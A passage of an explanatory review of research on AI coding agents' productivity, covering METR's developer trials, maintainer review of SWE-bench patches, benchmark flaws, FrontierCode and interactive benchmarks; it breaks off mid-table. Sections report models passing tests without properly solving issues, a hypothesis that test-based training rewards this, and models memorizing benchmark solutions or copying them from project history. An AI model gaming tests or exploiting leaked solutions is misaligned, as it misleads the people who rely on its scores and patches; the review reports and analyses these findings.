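The developer saves time only if writing the prompt, waiting for the agent and reviewing its patch take less than those 36 minutes in total. If these steps take 15 minutes, the whole job takes 57 minutes, 27% less than without AI. If they take 45 minutes, the job takes 87 minutes, 12% more than without AI.

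The 78-minute average covers all 18 issues, while the 42-minute average covers only the 15 that METR reviewed. The repair times are also rough guesses that METR staff made by comparing each patch with the human solution, which a developer doing the job would not have.

The four patches that passed the tests needed only about 26 minutes of repair. If those issues were of average length, that would leave 52 minutes for using the AI. But in ordinary work nobody has written the tests yet, so a developer can't tell as easily whether a patch would pass and has to review it to find out.

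These results help explain how a model could score well on benchmarks while developers using it were slower. METR had earlier estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeds half the time on tasks that take people about an hour. Its 38% success rate on the trial's issues, which averaged 1.3 hours, is consistent with that estimate, so the issues were not unusually hard for it when judged only by the tests. The hours are not quite comparable, because METR timed its other tasks on contractors who were new to the code. A job that takes an experienced contributor an hour would take a newcomer longer, so the trial's issues should have been harder than METR's other tasks of the same length, though METR concludes that they should have been easier.

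### Four maintainers and 296 patches

The earlier study covered only 15 patches from one model, and METR's staff don't maintain stdlib or Hypothesis. For a larger study published in March 2026, METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

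The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each one or requested changes. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. It did not tell the maintainers which patches humans had written, although they may sometimes have guessed from the style or remembered the original change. The maintainers saw the same task several times with patches from different models, but METR found no sign that this made them stricter or more lenient.

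Some of the conditions favoured the AI. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, and it removed debugging files that agents had left behind. But the maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks and had to rely on METR's assurance that the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

For the main results, maintainers reviewed only patches that had passed the tests, and METR counted all others as rejected. To check this assumption, METR also showed maintainers 31 patches that had failed, covering 27 tasks. The maintainers found an acceptable patch for only one of those tasks.

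### Adjusting for strict reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though every one of these had once been merged. Most of the rejected ones can't have been far off, because the maintainers judged that the human patches were on average 90% of the way to being mergeable. Reviewers evidently differ about the last details. To allow for this, METR computed

adjusted merge rate = share of AI patches accepted ÷ share of human patches accepted

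If maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted rate is 0.34 ÷ 0.68 = 50%. Test scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

The adjusted merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores (standard error 2.7 points). Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Together, these gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers accepted their patches on about 23%, or about 33% after the adjustment. Maintainers therefore rejected about 60% of the patches that passed, or a little over 40% after the adjustment, which METR summarizes as "roughly half".

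The division assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI patch as a good human one, and that they never accept a bad one. If they sometimes accept bad patches, the adjusted rates are too high. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. The true figure could easily be anywhere from 55% to 81%, and METR's confidence intervals don't account for this uncertainty. With the averages above, the gap would be between 16 and 30 points, which is a wide range but well above zero.

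METR also applied a lower standard, counting a patch as good enough if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. The scores were again about half the test scores, so missing finishing touches don't fully explain the gap.

The gap looks much larger when converted into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, and about 8 minutes when it meant the maintainers would merge the patch. Success falls slowly as SWE-bench tasks get longer, so a moderate drop in the success rate corresponds to a big drop in task length. These horizons are imprecise because the benchmark has few long tasks and METR had to extrapolate.

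Projects would have merged about half of the passing patches in the March study but none of those in the August study. The human solutions to the August issues were much larger, changing more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the March study. The August reviewers also counted missing tests as a fault.

### Why maintainers rejected patches

Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch did not properly solve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The first two are errors that the benchmark's tests had missed, so style alone does not explain the rejections.

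The mix of reasons why patches could not be merged changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced many more mergeable patches than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without properly solving the issue. Claude Opus 4 hardly increased the share of mergeable patches, but many more of its patches failed only on quality, where earlier ones had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in quality, and GPT-5 was clearly weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

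METR stresses that the merge rates reflect a single attempt without help, whereas human contributors can usually revise their work after review. It therefore doesn't treat the study as a fair comparison of AI and people, or claim that the agents couldn't produce mergeable work. Better prompts might have prevented many of the faults, and a round of comments might have led the agents to correct others. Researchers can test this by including a user in the session.

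### Is the gap growing?

If test scores rise faster than merge rates, benchmarks will overstate usefulness more with each new model. In the March data, test scores rose about 10 percentage points a year faster than adjusted merge rates. The standard error was 5.5 points, so chance would produce a difference that large about one time in twelve. When METR included only models that had led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12. On the scikit-learn tasks, merge rates rose faster than test scores. METR calls the evidence for a widening gap weak, which is fair for a trend based on five models.

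Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* goes further, concluding from the same numbers that language models had not become better at programming for over a year. The post compares three descriptions of the merge rates: a steadily rising line, a single step up in late 2024, and a flat line. The author left out each model in turn, fitted each description to the others, and measured how well it predicted the missing one. The flat line predicted best, with an average squared error of 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the rising line.

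The data can't support that. The three descriptions did almost equally badly, with predictions typically off by about 11, 11 and 10 percentage points (the square roots of the three errors). A flat line also has an advantage here, because a slope fitted to only four models can be far from the true one. By a rough calculation, each model's adjusted merge rate has a margin of error of about 12 points, enough to hide a substantial improvement. The reanalysis does show that METR's study doesn't prove that merge rates were rising.

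The choice of models makes the trend even harder to see. On the forum LessWrong, commenters on *Are LLMs not getting better?* pointed out that three of the five models were Sonnets, which were not Anthropic's largest, and that the study ended before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, when many users noticed a jump in quality. GPT-5, which had weaker code quality, also came late in the period and lowers the end of the trend line.

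### Training on what tests can check

Models might pass tests more often than they satisfy reviewers because of how they are trained, according to METR's August report. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a task many times, software checks each attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. If the check is a set of tests, a tidy patch and a messy one earn the same reward as long as both pass. METR hypothesises that models therefore improve faster at what software can check than at what reviewers also want, such as clear documentation and the reuse of existing code. The report suggests that this contributed to the contrast between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour time horizon and the slowdown in the first trial.

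Such training could also make benchmarks less informative, because it rewards a model for passing the tests even when its code doesn't do what the task requires. METR checked the August patches for code tailored to the tests, which the agent could not see, and found none.

The patches partly fit the hypothesis. In the August study, poor documentation and formatting were about as common whether or not the code worked, as one would expect if training had improved one skill without the other. The March results are more mixed. With Claude Opus 4, the main change was that patches failed on quality instead of failing the tests, which fits the hypothesis, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's gains in quality show that models can improve in both respects. Neither study tests the hypothesis directly, which would require comparing two versions of one model that differ only in the rewards used to train them.

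Developers can also train models with rewards that don't come from tests, such as another language model's assessment of whether code is readable or follows a project's conventions. METR considers it an open question how well this works on messy or subjective tasks. If it works well, the gap between passing tests and passing review may be temporary. METR also saw the agent make decent but incomplete progress on documentation and similar goals, so these skills may be improving as quickly as the ability to pass tests, from a lower starting point.

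### If agents take over the reviewing

Both studies treat a maintainer's judgement as the standard for good code, but that standard may not last. Maintainers want short, well-documented and consistent code partly because other people have to read it. Agents can search a large project quickly, and they can hold more in memory at once and type much faster than people. If agents do most of the later work, some of the faults in METR's table might matter little. METR notes that open-source projects may change their review standards substantially as agents write and review more of the code.

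One commenter on *Are LLMs not getting better?* thought a large professional project would reject most of his AI-written pull requests. But on his own one-person projects, he merges all of them automatically and deals with problems as they arise, because he gets ahead faster that way. A merge rate measured at scikit-learn is close to irrelevant for him.

In August, METR thought it somewhat unlikely that such standards would stop mattering, since documentation, tests and clean structure seem useful to anyone working on a large project, including an agent. The grapheme-cluster patch, for example, left stdlib with two pieces of code that count clusters, so whoever changes the counting rules, human or AI, must know to change both. A formatting error that a tool can repair in a second matters much less than duplicated logic, although either can block a merge.

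### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

Maintainers found the benchmark's tests too lenient with many patches, and OpenAI found them too strict with others. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

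OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, despite the screening in 2024. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. For example, the tests for a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called "get_annotation". That name appears nowhere in the task, so a solution that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the task does not mention. One such task comes from a pull request that fixed three issues in SymPy, a mathematics library. The tests cover all three issues, but the task description includes only one.

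The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult, and amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. METR's reviewers had found acceptable work among the failed patches for only one task in 27, but their sample was small and not random. If the tests wrongly rejected more good patches than METR assumed, the true merge rates are somewhat higher and the true gap is somewhat smaller than 24 points.

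The other reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their solutions during training. SWE-bench consists of public code, and people discuss it widely online. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these, a Django task, require a parameter called "edit_only", which the issue doesn't specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django added the parameter in about version 4.1.

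OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the solution and tried to elicit what the other model had memorized, while a further model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced parts of task descriptions or human solutions. Gemini did so for one task when given only its identification number. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model had memorized, so the effect on scores is unclear. Memorization could also have raised the merge rates in METR's study, because maintainers had already accepted any patch that a model memorized from the project's history.

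Later scores strengthen the case against the benchmark. If the 82 flawed tasks can't be solved without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0%, according to a table of company-reported results in R&D World (2026), so it must have passed at least about 57 of the flawed tasks. Either it had memorized details of the solutions or it had become very good at guessing what the original developers did; the score alone doesn't show which. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

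### What replaced it

OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, which has longer and more realistic tasks from a wider set of projects. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed them, with a researcher making the final decision, and this review confirmed 200 as broken, while human engineers confirmed 249. Some tests were again too strict, and others covered so little that incomplete solutions passed. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation less than half a year after making it. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history,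 according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

OpenAI blames the way both benchmarks were made. Open-source issues and tests come out of long conversations between people, and the tests are meant to check one particular change, not to define every acceptable solution. OpenAI now favours tasks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

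FrontierCode, which Cognition released in June 2026, follows that approach and tries to measure what METR's maintainers judged. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote 150 tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each, and also wrote the grading criteria. Some criteria are blockers, which a patch must meet to be mergeable. A patch that misses a blocker scores zero, and any other patch is scored on how many of the weighted criteria it meets.

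Ordinary tests check whether the code works. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the old, faulty code, where they must fail, and limits which files the agent may change and how much. A language model judges readability and style. Another adapts the tests when a correct solution uses different names, which addresses the problem with "get_annotation".

One task shows how strict this is. The agent must write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a C++ project. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest the old way. The output is the same today, but if someone later changes the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line will go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero.

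At its release, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best scores, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. The same model scored 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the gap does not measure how many passing patches are unmergeable, but it shows how much room for improvement remained once quality counted. Cognition, which sells coding agents, keeps its tasks private to avoid contamination, but this also prevents outsiders from auditing them as OpenAI audited the SWE-bench family.

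By September 2026, the coding results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* no longer included any version of SWE-bench. The main public benchmarks were FrontierCode 1.1; DeepSWE, whose tasks need larger patches than FrontierCode's; and Terminal-Bench, in which agents work through a command line.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | DeepSWE 1.1 | FrontierCode 1.1, hardest 100 tasks | FrontierCode 1.1, all 150 tasks |
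|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 74.1% | 53.3% | 64.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 67.4% | 50.9% | 63.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.6% | 73.7% | 53.4% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.1% | 73.8% | 43.6% | 56.3% |

How a model compares with others can depend heavily on the benchmark. Gemini 3.8 Flash is level with the best models on DeepSWE but far behind them on Terminal-Bench. Cursor, which sees how programmers use the models, built its own benchmark because public scores no longer matched developers' reactions to new models, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional article about a customer.

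The best FrontierCode score on the hardest 100 tasks rose from 34% in June to 53% in September. Some of that rise may come from the change of version. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the new version gives zero to runs that looked up solutions online but permits other uses of the internet. Cognition has since moved to version 2.0, whose scores Epoch AI lists separately. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November, reports that GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on version 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost.

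Instructions may account for part of these scores too. For FrontierCode, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra extra guidance similar to what its coding product Codex uses. The guidance included instructions to reuse existing functions, follow the project's conventions and avoid unrelated changes, and it ended with "The goal is clean, mergeable code." The agents in METR's August study had no such guidance, and several of their faults would have violated it.

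## August 2025–February 2026: METR's second trial and its selection problem

METR started a second trial in August 2025 to find out whether the result of its first trial still held with newer AI tools. By February 2026 it had concluded that this kind of trial no longer produced reliable results, mainly because many developers did not want to do half of their work without AI.

### Less time with AI, but an uncertain result

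Ten of the 57 developers had taken part in the first trial. METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of open-source projects, including smaller and newer ones. The developers had a median of ten years' experience, and together they worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. As before, METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI. But METR now paid $50 an hour instead of $150, and many open-source developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

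| Group | Change in completion time | Confidence interval | Speed compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 times |
| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 times |

The minus signs mean that tasks took less time with AI. Some accounts have misread METR's phrase "speedup of -18%" as a second slowdown. An article from the publisher O'Reilly correctly reports an improvement in speed but puts it at 18%, when taking 18% less time means working about 22% faster. The blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) warns against citing the trial as proof of an 18% productivity boost. Both groups' intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

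The gap between the two groups could also easily be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the change since the first trial, from 19% more time to 18% less. If the two trials are treated as independent, the published intervals imply that chance would produce a change that large only about one time in forty. But the 19% comes from all 16 original developers, and the six who didn't return may have differed from the ten who did.

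### Tasks that never reached the random draw

METR found that a growing share of developers would not join or stay in a study that required them to do half their tasks without AI. Those who refused probably expected AI to help them the most. If they are right about their own work, the trial understates how much time AI saves developers in general.

Even among the people who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR in a survey that they were not submitting some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

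Withholding the tasks best suited to AI shrinks the measured benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI cuts eight of them to 57 minutes each, a 5% saving, and the other two to 15 minutes each. With AI, all ten take 486 minutes instead of 600, a saving of 19%. If she keeps those two tasks out of the trial, researchers can measure only the 5% saving on the other eight. Randomization can't correct this, because it applies only to the tasks she submits.

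The 30–50% is a share of developers, and METR does not report what share of tasks they withheld. If 40% of developers each withheld a quarter of their tasks, only 10% of all tasks would be missing. If AI would have cut the time on those tasks by 75%, compared with 6% on the submitted tasks, the overall saving would be about 13%, assuming all tasks were equally long. The overall saving would be larger if developers mostly withheld long tasks, as the remark about the 20-hour issues suggests.

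### The pay cut as another explanation

Based on its interviews and surveys, METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals, but it acknowledges that the lower pay probably contributed. The refusals therefore don't by themselves show that AI had become much more useful.

The 20-hour issue shows why pay matters. Outside the trial, the developer would use AI and finish in two hours. In the trial, a fair coin flip would decide whether AI was allowed, so the expected time would be 11 hours, the average of 2 and 20. The developer would therefore work nine extra hours on average, for expected pay of $550 at the new rate or $1,650 at the old one. Someone who would have accepted the old offer might refuse the new one even if AI had not improved.

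If low pay makes people withhold the tasks that suit AI best, the direction of the bias stays the same. The direction is less clear for developers who declined only because $50 was below their usual rate, since they may not benefit more from AI than those who joined. METR changed the pay and the period at the same time, so the trial can't separate the effects of pay and better tools.

### Unfinished tasks and agents working in parallel

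Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had been randomly assigned to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned this way. The first trial had no such imbalance. If the tasks that developers gave up were mostly hard ones, AI would appear to save less time than it did. Adjusting for the time developers forecast removes only the part of this bias that comes from difficulty they foresaw.

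Agents also made it harder to say how long a task took. Developers told METR that they often worked on something unrelated while an agent was running. In an invented example, two tasks would each take 50 minutes without AI. With an agent, each needs 10 minutes of instructions, 40 minutes of running time and 10 minutes of review. The developer starts the second task as soon as the first agent is running, and finishes both after 70 minutes.

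| What she records | Total for both tasks | Change from 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Each task from start to finish | 120 minutes | +20% |
| Time until both are finished | 70 minutes | −30% |
| Only the minutes she spends on them | 40 minutes | −60% |

The first method counts the overlapping time twice. The last is right if she does other useful work during the 30 minutes when both agents are running, but it makes AI look too good if she spends those minutes waiting or loses time switching between tasks. Errors can therefore make AI look better or worse, depending on how people record their time.

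METR (2026) avoided the double counting in a note on transcripts of its own staff's work with Claude Code. It divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted those in which a person typed a message to an agent, counting each window once however many sessions the person was using. This gives a rough total for the day, but a trial that randomizes individual tasks still has to divide that total between them. The staff member with the largest estimated time savings ran at least 2.3 main agents at once on average, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR suggests that trials in which people do one issue at a time may understate what AI can do. But data from one heavy user can't show that running more agents caused the larger savings, and some of the extra tasks may have had little value.

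### Biases in the other direction

At least one problem with the trial could exaggerate the benefit of AI rather than hide it. Developers knew when they could not use AI, and those who disliked working that way may have put in less effort. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls this resentful demoralization and warns that it makes the benefit look larger. People may also work harder without AI to prove they can keep up, which would make the benefit look smaller. METR did not measure either reaction.

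Some developers also said the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI, for example in how much documentation or how many tests they wrote. The task times understate AI's benefit if developers did more with it, and overstate the benefit if they accepted worse code.

Others had begun to choose different kinds of tasks because they had agents. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) illustrates why this matters with an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents. If she still divides her day equally between the two, she produces four documents and eight pull requests.

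With AI, her old work would take six hours instead of eight, a 33% gain in speed. Her new work takes eight hours with AI and would have taken 12 without it, a 50% gain. The increase in the value of her work should lie between these two figures, because she has moved towards work that AI sped up more but that she had considered less worthwhile. If value equals the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, it rises by 41%. This ordering assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task, which the developers in the first trial did not.

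The tasks in METR's trials probably fall between the old mix of tasks and the new one, according to a report on a later METR survey (METR, 2026). The time saved may therefore overstate the gain in value on these tasks, even though leaving out the withheld tasks makes the measured saving too small.

### How much larger might the benefit be?

METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the time AI saved these developers. Based partly on conversations with participants, it also thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025. But it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. METR is more confident in its *Progress Report* (2026), which states that the new data suggest "material acceleration" from recent models.

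The selection plausibly made the trial understate AI's benefit, because developers mostly withheld tasks on which they expected AI to help a lot. Such expectations had contained some information in the first trial, where AI did not slow developers down on the issues for which they forecast the largest savings. But developers in that trial also overestimated the average benefit by about 40 percentage points, so developers' reluctance to work without AI can't show how much time they would lose.

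In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) looked for evidence of selection in the tasks that developers did submit. Using a regression like METR's, TFD estimated a time saving of 6% across the whole sample. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. This is consistent with developers withholding tasks on which AI would have saved more time, but the evidence is weak. TFD tried several cut-offs and chose one that gave a large difference, did not report how uncertain the estimates were, and measured the forecast saving in minutes, so the first group probably contains many long tasks.

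TFD also estimated the effect for each developer with a model that lets both people's general speed and their benefit from AI vary. The largest individual saving was 25%. TFD then made a deliberately generous guess about the missing data, in three steps:

- Half of the tasks are missing and have an effect 7 points larger than the sample average, the difference between 12% and 5%. The average then rises from 6% to about 10%.
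- The missing developers all benefit as much as the best one in the sample. With the same adjustment for missing tasks, their saving is about 29%.
- Half of the developers are missing, so the overall saving is the average of these two figures, or roughly 20%.

TFD stresses that this can't correct for selection, because nobody has data on the missing tasks. Assuming that half are missing is probably too much, since METR believes selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks. But 20% isn't an upper limit, because TFD's calculation doesn't allow for savings as large as 90%, such as when a task takes two hours instead of 20. However, the reanalysis shows modest variation within the sample, so a very large average benefit would require the missing work to be quite unlike the work METR observed.

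### What else METR could do

METR listed six other ways to study productivity. Each avoids some of the trial's problems but has weaknesses of its own.

| Design | What it improves | What it makes worse |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trial, possibly with higher pay | Fewer people refuse, withhold tasks or leave them unfinished | A short, intense period may not resemble ordinary work, and people can save AI-suited tasks for afterwards |
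| Each developer uses AI for all tasks or for none | Developers have less reason to withhold particular tasks | More people may refuse, and differences between people make the result less precise |
| One set task for everyone | Nobody can choose tasks that suit AI or avoid them | The result depends on the task the researchers choose, which may be unlike the participants' own work |
| Observational data | Nobody has to give up AI, and the work is real | People use AI where they expect it to help, and there is no random comparison group |
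| Questionnaires | Nobody has to give up AI, and questions can cover the whole job | People misjudge how long their work would have taken without AI |
| Autonomous evaluations | No participants can refuse or select tasks | The results leave out the time people spend instructing the AI and checking its work |

Raising pay is the most direct remedy for refusals, but it gets more expensive as AI improves. At the original rate of $150 an hour, the 20-hour issue would cost METR $3,000 without AI and $300 with it.

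Randomizing whole developers does little about refusals, because someone unwilling to do half of their tasks without AI is even less likely to agree to do all of them that way. It also needs far more people. In METR's design, each developer works both with and without AI, so a fast developer speeds up both groups. When whole developers are randomized, chance can put several fast ones in the group with AI, and their speed then looks like an effect of the tool. The Copilot experiments at three companies gave a wide interval even with thousands of developers, partly because take-up of the tool was low. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adds the risk of contamination, in which people in the group without AI get it anyway or receive AI-written material from colleagues, making the benefit look smaller than it is.

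A set task prevents participants from withholding work, but it is open to METR's own objection to the early laboratory trials, that a self-contained exercise requires little knowledge of an existing project. Some people will also refuse to work without AI. *METR's developer productivity research* expresses doubt that an effective controlled experiment is practical now that everyone uses AI. One alternative is to compare two AI models, as in METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), in which every participant had either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody has to give up AI in such a trial, but it can only measure how much more one model helps than another.

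## 2025–2026: coding agents tested with a user in the session

In an ordinary SWE-bench run, the agent gets one message and then works alone. It can't ask what an unclear request means, and nobody corrects its first attempt, changes a requirement after seeing the result, or takes over to finish the job by hand. METR's maintainers likewise judged patches that nobody had revised.

Professional developers expect agents to consult them. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (Dong, Sampath and colleagues, 2025) analysed 91 files of standing instructions that engineers at a large technology company had written for a coding agent. Among other things, the engineers told the agent to ask for help when unsure and to present a plan for approval before acting.

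In an invented example, a user writes only "The dates in the export are wrong." She could mean that every date is a day early, or that the day and month are swapped. Two agents can both fix either fault when given a full bug report, so their autonomous scores are equal. The first agent asks which fault she means. She spends one minute answering and ten reviewing the patch, for a total of 11 minutes. The second agent guesses. If it guesses right, she spends only ten minutes on review. If it guesses wrong, she spends ten minutes reviewing a useless patch, one explaining the problem, and ten reviewing a second patch, for a total of 21. With even odds, she spends an average of 15.5 minutes when using the second agent.

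But if the second agent can work out the likely fault from the code and guesses right more than about 91% of the time, it demands less of her than the agent that always asks.

### What users do in recorded sessions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from more than 700 public repositories. The developers had installed a tool that records their sessions and tracks which committed lines came from the agent.

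In the sessions with Claude Code, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of turns. They interrupted it in another 4.5%. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

Of the code the agents wrote, 59.4% reached a commit. The agents replaced about 8%, typically after the user objected, and users deleted about 30% or left it out of their commits. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, 65% of its output reached a commit, which could mean that the code was better or that users checked it less.

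A session can succeed even if the user corrects the agent. A language model rated each session's success from 0 to 100 and gave 87.5% of sessions at least 50. Many corrections may be normal steps towards a result the user could not fully describe in advance, and the logs can't show how many the agent would have prevented by asking a question. A language model also assigned the push-back labels. The developers were early adopters who agreed to publish their sessions, so the percentages may be different in a typical company.

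The logs also contain work that patch benchmarks leave out. The most common specific request, making up 18% of prompts, was to explain existing code. In a quarter of the sessions, the developer wrote all the committed code.

### Ambig-SWE: issues with the details removed

To test whether agents can make up for a vague request, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, had GPT-4o shorten the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The short versions keep the technical terms but drop details such as code samples and error messages. The researchers then compared three settings:

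- Full: the agent gets the original issue and works alone.
- Hidden: it gets the short version and works alone.
- Interaction: it gets the short version and can question a simulated user, a language model that plays the programmer.

GPT-4o also simulated the user. It had the original issue and the names of the files that needed changes, and it replied "I don't have that information" to questions about anything else. The final patch counted as a success if it passed the benchmark's usual tests.

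All six models did significantly better with interaction, by up to 74% in relative terms. At that maximum, a model that solved 20% of the short issues alone would solve about 35%. But none matched its score on the full issues. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-issue score, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku about 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. Haiku solved far fewer issues than 3.5 Sonnet (26.8% compared with 39.6%) but recovered about the same share of its full-issue score, so the ability to use a user's answers does not simply follow from coding ability. The ratios are safer to cite than the absolute scores of the two strongest models, because the paper's table implies that Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder solved about 62% and 55% with interaction, while its text gives both scores as below 50%.

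In that experiment the instructions forced the agents to ask questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran another in which asking was optional and issues were either short or complete. When the prompt merely allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked them on 56% of the short issues and 8% of the complete ones. When the prompt stressed that questions were critical to success, those rates were 82% and 3%. With that same prompt, Llama 3.1 asked questions on nearly all issues, including 93% of the complete ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the instructions. A score from the compulsory setting shows how well an agent can work when it gets answers, but the agent may never ask a question under its default instructions.

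The kind of question matters too. The Claude Sonnet models usually searched the code first, then asked roughly four questions about behaviour that they could not determine from the code. Qwen 3 Coder, when forced to ask, averaged six questions and gained little more information. DeepSeek often asked about implementation details that the user did not know.

Real underspecified issues in SWE-bench contained more error messages, code and steps for reproducing the problem than GPT-4o's short summaries, so an agent might need to ask fewer questions in practice. Some models may also have solved the summarized issues from memory. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes supplied missing details from its own knowledge, which would make asking questions look less valuable than it is on a new project.

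### Dialogue-SWEBench: a conversation from the first message

King and Flanigan use the same 500 tasks but hide even more, starting the agent with only a short request based on the issue's title. They removed details that would let an agent skip the conversation, and checked every request by hand. Llama 3.3 70B plays the user and is given the full issue text and a short personality description, but not the human solution or the tests. Before each reply reaches the agent, the same model checks it for invented facts and for claims the user could not make, such as having run the new code. The final patch is scored with the original tests.

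The table shows the share of tasks that two OpenAI models solved under each of three sets of instructions. The agent had the same tools under all three, including one for messaging the user.

| Agent's instructions | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard OpenHands | 34.3% | 47.5% |
| OpenHands with Ambig-SWE's instructions for consulting the user | 54.2% | 54.6% |
| OpenHands with a running list of details still to find out | 58.8% | 58.0% |

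GPT-5 scored 13 points higher than GPT-5-mini with the standard instructions, but they scored about the same when both had to consult the user. This supports King and Flanigan's conclusion that models good at coding aren't always good at dialogue, although a difference of less than a point on 500 tasks doesn't show that GPT-5-mini is better. The comparison also doesn't include a run with the complete issues, so it doesn't show how far each model fell from its autonomous score.

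One easy task, writing a function that raised an error on improper inputs, suggests why GPT-5 lost its lead. GPT-5-mini asked two useful questions. GPT-5 sent a long list of questions, and the simulated user answered only two. GPT-5 did not repeat its question about improper inputs and wrote code that ignored such inputs instead of raising an error. This is a single case, but OpenHands users were also less satisfied with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4.

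On a sample of 50 tasks, King and Flanigan made the user unavailable after the first message. Without the user's answers, GPT-5-mini's score fell from 68% to 40%, and GPT-5's from 58% to 44%.

### Requirements that arrive during the work

In both of those benchmarks, the user has one fixed problem and mostly waits for questions. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates a user who reviews the work and adds requirements one at a time. The simulated user's personality is based on the most common type in SWE-chat, an expert who writes short messages and objects to details. This user can search the project's files and read the agent's changes before replying.

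The study has an unusually direct comparison with the autonomous setting, because the same 75 tasks and the same scoring apply to both.

| Model | All instructions at the start | Requirements from a simulated user |
|---|---|---|
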